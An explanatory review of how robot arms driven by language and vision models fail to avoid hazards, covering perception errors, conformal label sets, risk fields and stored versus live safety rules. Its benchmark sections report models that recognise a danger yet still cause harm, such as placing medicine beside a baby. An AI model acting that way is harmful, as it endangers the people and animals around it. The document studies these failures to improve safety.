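Several papers on robot arms trace failures to the points or outlines that the code receives. *ZeroMimic* (2025) prints the code that ReKep generated for putting a bag of pasta in a drawer. The code treats one keypoint as the pasta and another as the drawer, but both lie on the background. ReKep's vision program had trouble placing any reliable keypoint inside the empty drawer, so even a better language model might have had no correct keypoint to choose.

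*Robotic Manipulation by Imitating Generated Videos Without Physical Demonstrations* (2025) attributes most of ReKep's failures in its tests to inaccurate keypoints. In one image of a lid, none of the keypoints was on the handle. Clutter makes the problem worse. In a crowded scene in *ManiAgent* (2025), the keypoints often missed the target object.

These three papers compare ReKep with their own systems, which creates an incentive to look for its faults. But *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar weakness in its own system, where choosing keypoints was the most common cause among 48 failures.

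Other failures come from the cameras and detectors. In *KUDA* (2025), perception caused most errors, and the software sometimes failed to separate two adjacent cubes. It could similarly treat a laptop and a tray as one object if they touch. *UniManip* (2026) reports that transparent and reflective objects, such as plastic bottles, can give noisy depth readings. Grasps failed in 16% of all trials in its hardest tasks, which the paper attributes mainly to estimating depth from a single view. Depth errors on a glass vase would put the avoidance map in the wrong place even if the label and the rule were correct.

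All of these are failures to complete a task. None of the papers measures how often the same errors leave a hazard unprotected.

### Planning for several possible labels

A robot that is unsure whether an object is a tray or a laptop can plan for both. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a single label with a set of labels, sized so that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate.

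Suppose software scores how badly an image matches each label, with 0 for a perfect match. An engineer tests it on nine objects whose true labels are known. The highest score for a true label is 0.24, for a shiny kettle, and the engineer uses that as the threshold. If a tenth object comes from the same mix of objects, each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest true-label score. The tenth object's true label therefore scores above 0.24 one time in ten, so the set of all labels that score 0.24 or less contains the true label 90% of the time.

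The robot now sees a flat black object:

| Label | Score | In the set | Clearance needed |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Tray | 0.20 | Yes | 0 cm |
| Laptop | 0.23 | Yes | 20 cm |
| Book | 0.31 | No | 10 cm |

The best single label is "tray", which would let the cup pass directly overhead. When the robot uses the set of labels instead, it applies the largest clearance among them, 20 cm.

The 90% rate depends on the new object coming from the same mix as the nine test objects. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) makes the same assumption about whole environments. Unusual scenes are the most likely to violate it. The rate is also an average. If 5% of objects are unusual and the set is wrong for all of them, being right for 94.7% of the ordinary ones still gives 90% overall.

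Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoSMO*, adjust the threshold while the robot moves. A slower but more reliable labeller, such as a larger model, later supplies the true labels of nearby objects. The software then updates the miss rate α<sub>t</sub> that it uses to set the threshold:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t).$$

Here α is the target miss rate, γ sets the size of the adjustment, and *e*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the set for any nearby object left out the true label and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α<sub>t</sub> by 0.045, which makes later sets larger. Each step without a miss raises α<sub>t</sub> by 0.005. Nine such steps cancel one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 10% even if the mix of objects changes.

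That result compares the current threshold with observations from some time ago. For the robot's present surroundings, the bound on the long-run rate of unsafe steps is

$$\alpha+\tau\Delta+2\varepsilon,$$

where τ is the delay in steps, Δ is the most that the distribution of scores can change in one step, and ε allows for dependence between successive steps. With a delay of ten steps, a Δ of 0.01 and no dependence, the bound is 20%. A robot that goes from a tidy office straight into a cluttered workshop could have a Δ so large that the bound means nothing.

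The guarantee also requires the true label to be in CoSMO's dictionary, which starts empty and grows as the labeller names new objects. If no known label fits, the software adds no clearance beyond ordinary collision avoidance. If a wrong label fits, the robot uses that label's clearance, and the guarantee does not apply.

The main test used 2,195 simulated navigation episodes, without an arm. The figures are percentages of episodes:

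| Method | Reached every target | Entered a forbidden clearance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Collision avoidance only | 11.3 | 25.5 |
| Best single label | 18.4 | 13.1 |
| Largest clearance around every object | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| CoSMO | 13.8 | 9.8 |

CoSMO was almost as safe as using the largest clearance, and it finished more episodes. But Wang and colleagues chose tables, cabinets, chests of drawers, showers and televisions as the hazards because they appear often, so the test gives little evidence about rare objects.

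In 30 trials with a real four-legged robot, the best single label was correct 58% of the time, while the set of labels contained the true one 91% of the time. The robot still entered a forbidden clearance in five trials.

### Empty cups and closed lids

A correct label can leave out the fact that matters. The laptop rule needs to distinguish a full cup from an empty one:

```
def allowed(cup, laptop):
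    return cup.is_empty or not above(cup, laptop)
```

Code that uses `is_empty` is easy to write, but the robot also needs a way to determine its value. *STATUS Bench* (Ukai and Kurita, 2025) tested whether VLMs can recognise object states such as open or closed and on or off. Each model had to identify an object's state, pick the matching image and describe the change between two images. Under this strict scoring, most open-weight models did no better than chance. Newer models may have improved, but an image taken from the side still doesn't show what is inside an opaque cup.

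*VLA-Touch* (2025) describes a robot that checks by touch whether a cup is empty. The arm lifts the cup slightly, and a sensor in the gripper measures the force. The largest reading is about 0.55 for an empty cup and 1.1 for a full one. The arm has to lift the cup to carry it anyway, so the planner could choose a route after this measurement. Until then, `is_empty` should be false, because a needless detour does less harm than a spill.

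### A shelf between the cup and the laptop

Lee and colleagues' risk field, published in September 2026, assigns a lower risk when something is between the held object and the hazard. For each pair of objects, a language model supplies six weights between 0 and 1, one for each direction, and a distance σ over which the risk fades. For a cup of water and a laptop, the weight for "above" would be close to 1.

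Software then measures two distances from each point in the workspace to the laptop. One is the straight-line distance *d*<sub>line</sub>, and the other is the length *d*<sub>free</sub> of the shortest route that does not pass through anything solid. Their ratio is

$$A=\frac{d_{\text{line}}}{d_{\text{free}}},$$

which is 1 when nothing is in the way and smaller when an obstacle forces a detour. If *w* is the weight for the point's direction, the risk is

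$$V=\phi(Aw)\,e^{-d_{\text{free}}^{2}/(2\sigma^{2})},\qquad \phi(u)=50u+(10^{6}-50)\,u^{200}.$$

The function φ turns weights very close to 1 into something near a prohibition and leaves smaller ones as ordinary costs.

In one test, a point was 23 cm from the laptop in a straight line, and a table above the laptop lengthened the free route to 39.5 cm, so *A* was 0.582. With a weight of 0.99999 and a σ of 15 cm, the risk depended on which distances the formula used:

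| Formula | Risk at the same point |
|---|---:|
| Straight-line distance only | 308,000 |
| Free route in the fading term only | 31,100 |
| Free route in both terms | 0.91 |

Most of the drop comes from the power of 200, which also makes the field sensitive to small obstacles. Suppose a laptop is 23 cm below the cup, and a long plank, 11 cm wide, lies halfway between them. The shortest free route is only about 5% longer than the straight line, but φ falls from about 998,000 to less than 100, even though a full cup of water would run off both sides of the plank. The formula measures the distance around an obstacle, which is only a rough guide to where water goes. A wire rack that the map records as solid would also count as a shield.

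The drops in average risk described earlier are relative to planning for collisions alone, and they came with longer paths. Near the fragile objects, average risk fell from 0.654 to 0.014 while the path grew from 0.96 m to 1.86 m. Near the hot stove, it fell from 0.275 to 0.014 while the path grew from 1.45 m to 1.75 m. None of the three planning scenes tested shielding, so the experiments show that the risk drops behind a table or a wall but not that the arm then takes the shorter route.

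Lee and colleagues also compared the weights from three language models with human ratings. The models matched the human ratings on whether a pair was risky in 27, 28 and 29 of 30 cases. With this method, a model does not need to account for the shelf in advance, because software calculates the shelf's effect from the scene's geometry.

### Conditions and changes

STPR's kitchen function takes only a point's coordinates, so the model decides whether an animal is there once, when it writes the code. If the raccoon leaves, the kitchen stays closed until the model writes a new function. A function with access to current detections could check the condition each time:

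```
def forbidden(x, y, z, detections):
    return in_kitchen(x, y) and "animal" in detections
```

This version reopens the kitchen when the raccoon leaves, but also when the raccoon walks behind a counter and out of the camera's view. A safer version would keep the kitchen closed until the robot has confirmed that the room is empty.

Stored rules can also become outdated when the scene changes. Lee and colleagues keep the weights for each pair of objects in a database and call a language model for each new pair, which took about two seconds in their test. Reusing the weights is almost instant, but someone who empties a cup labeled "cup of water" must also change the label. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues build their pillar from a single image, so it cannot follow a laptop that moves.

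Ravichandran and colleagues compared rules written in advance with rules written from live images. In 60 simulated runs with mobile robots, half of the tasks would have led the robot into danger. The robot handled 16.6% of these dangerous tasks safely when a language model wrote the rules before the robot entered the building, and 93.3% when a VLM wrote them from live images. The second result was close to the 96.6% achieved with correct rules supplied by people.

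The gap probably overstates the disadvantage of storing code. The model that wrote the early rules had no information about the place and produced general advice, such as avoiding hazard signs. VoxPoser's model at least has the instruction and information about the objects on the table.

Live rules can also arrive too late. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute two of CORE's three failures in simulation to the VLM recognising the danger too late. In a separate comparison of models, the VLM took 4.1 seconds per answer. On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 runs. An overcautious rule caused one failure, and the other three came from objects that the software misidentified or mislocated.

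### Current models controlling an arm

Perception matters less in the largest recent test with a simulated arm. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve VLMs control of an arm in 91 hazardous household scenes. The models chose motions directly, with no written constraints. One instruction was to close a microwave while a cat sat in the path of the door. None of the tasks could be done safely, so the right response was always to refuse.

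Pooled over all models, 37.4% of attempts ended in harm. Chang and colleagues sorted these attempts by the short comments that the models wrote after each action. The table converts their figures into percentages of all attempts:

| Model | Harm | Hazard or victim never mentioned | Misperceived | Mentioned, but not as a danger | Danger recognised, but harm still caused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
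| Claude Fable 5.2 | 26.0 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 23.8 | 9.2 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.2 | 20.9 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 14.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63.4 | 37.7 | 3.7 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| All twelve | 37.4 | 18.2 | 3.3 | 9.8 | 6.1 |

Misperception was the least common cause of failure, although a model whose output never mentions a cat may have failed to detect it. Every hazard was visible from the main camera, so the scenes left out most of the perception problems that affect real robot arms.

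The models usually recognised the danger when asked. GPT-6 Luna judged 95.6% of the instructions risky but caused harm in 63.4% of attempts when it controlled the arm. If a system asked the model for this judgment first and turned it into a constraint, the arm might avoid much of the harm, but Chang and colleagues did not test that. They also asked for the judgment only on hazardous instructions, so a model that called every instruction risky would have scored 100%.

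The models did worse with less obvious dangers. When the task was to put medicine or a cleaning product next to food or within reach of a baby or a kitten, 61.1% of attempts ended in harm, and the models mentioned the hazard in only 7.8%. In some of these scenes, Claude Fable 5.2 placed medicine next to a baby while taking care not to touch the baby. A clearance rule written with the same misunderstanding would keep the gripper, but not the medicine, away from the baby.

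An older test, *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), includes tasks that the arm can make safe. In one, a simulated arm has to water a plant near a power strip, which it should move out of the way first. In one version of the test, GPT-4o mini identified the electrical hazard in all 100 attempts. In 52 of them, its first plan included a step for putting the power strip down somewhere safe but no step for picking it up, and all 52 attempts ended unsafely. A current model would probably make this mistake less often.

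### What a stronger model could repair

Better models should reduce failures of attention and planning. Claude Fable 5.2 failed to mention the hazard or the victim in 4.4% of attempts, compared with 37.7% for GPT-6 Luna. A stronger model could also choose the right keypoint when one exists, or remember that a rule has a condition. But it might still recognise a danger and cause harm anyway, which Claude Fable 5.2 did more often than GPT-6 Luna.

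Some perception failures would remain even with a stronger language model, because the model never receives the necessary information. It cannot recover the position of a glass vase from bad depth readings alone, or tell from one photograph whether an opaque cup is full. These cases need another camera angle, a touch sensor or a cautious default. A stronger model could help by having the robot take the missing measurement, if the system allows it.

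Other failures come from how people chose to represent constraints. A function that accepts only coordinates cannot respond when the raccoon leaves, even if a perfect model wrote it. If a menu offers only "above" and "near", the model cannot express that a shelf makes "above" safe. Engineers can fix this by giving the code more inputs, or by having software calculate the effect of the surroundings, as in Lee and colleagues' field. The extra inputs can introduce new perception errors.

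### Changing one thing at a time

To find out how much each cause contributes, researchers could start with one ordinary scene, such as an arm carrying water past a laptop, and change it in the six ways listed above. Each change would need a dangerous and a harmless version, such as a loose lid and a tight one.

They would then run the same scenes with an older or a current model, camera data or exact positions and states, and a fixed menu of rules or freely written code. Failures that disappear with exact data come from perception. Those that disappear with the current model come from the older model's reasoning, and those that disappear only with free code come from the limits of the fixed menu. About 100 independent dangerous scenes for each of the six changes would keep the margin of error on each failure rate to at most 10 percentage points at 95% confidence.

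The supporters' case also depends on how often such scenes occur. If an arm makes 20 trips past a laptop each day and one trip in 1,000 involves an unusual hazard, it meets about seven such hazards a year. A system that fails in half of them would cause three or four accidents a year, even if it never failed in an ordinary scene. None of these experiments measured how often unusual hazards occur, but recordings from real homes could provide that figure.
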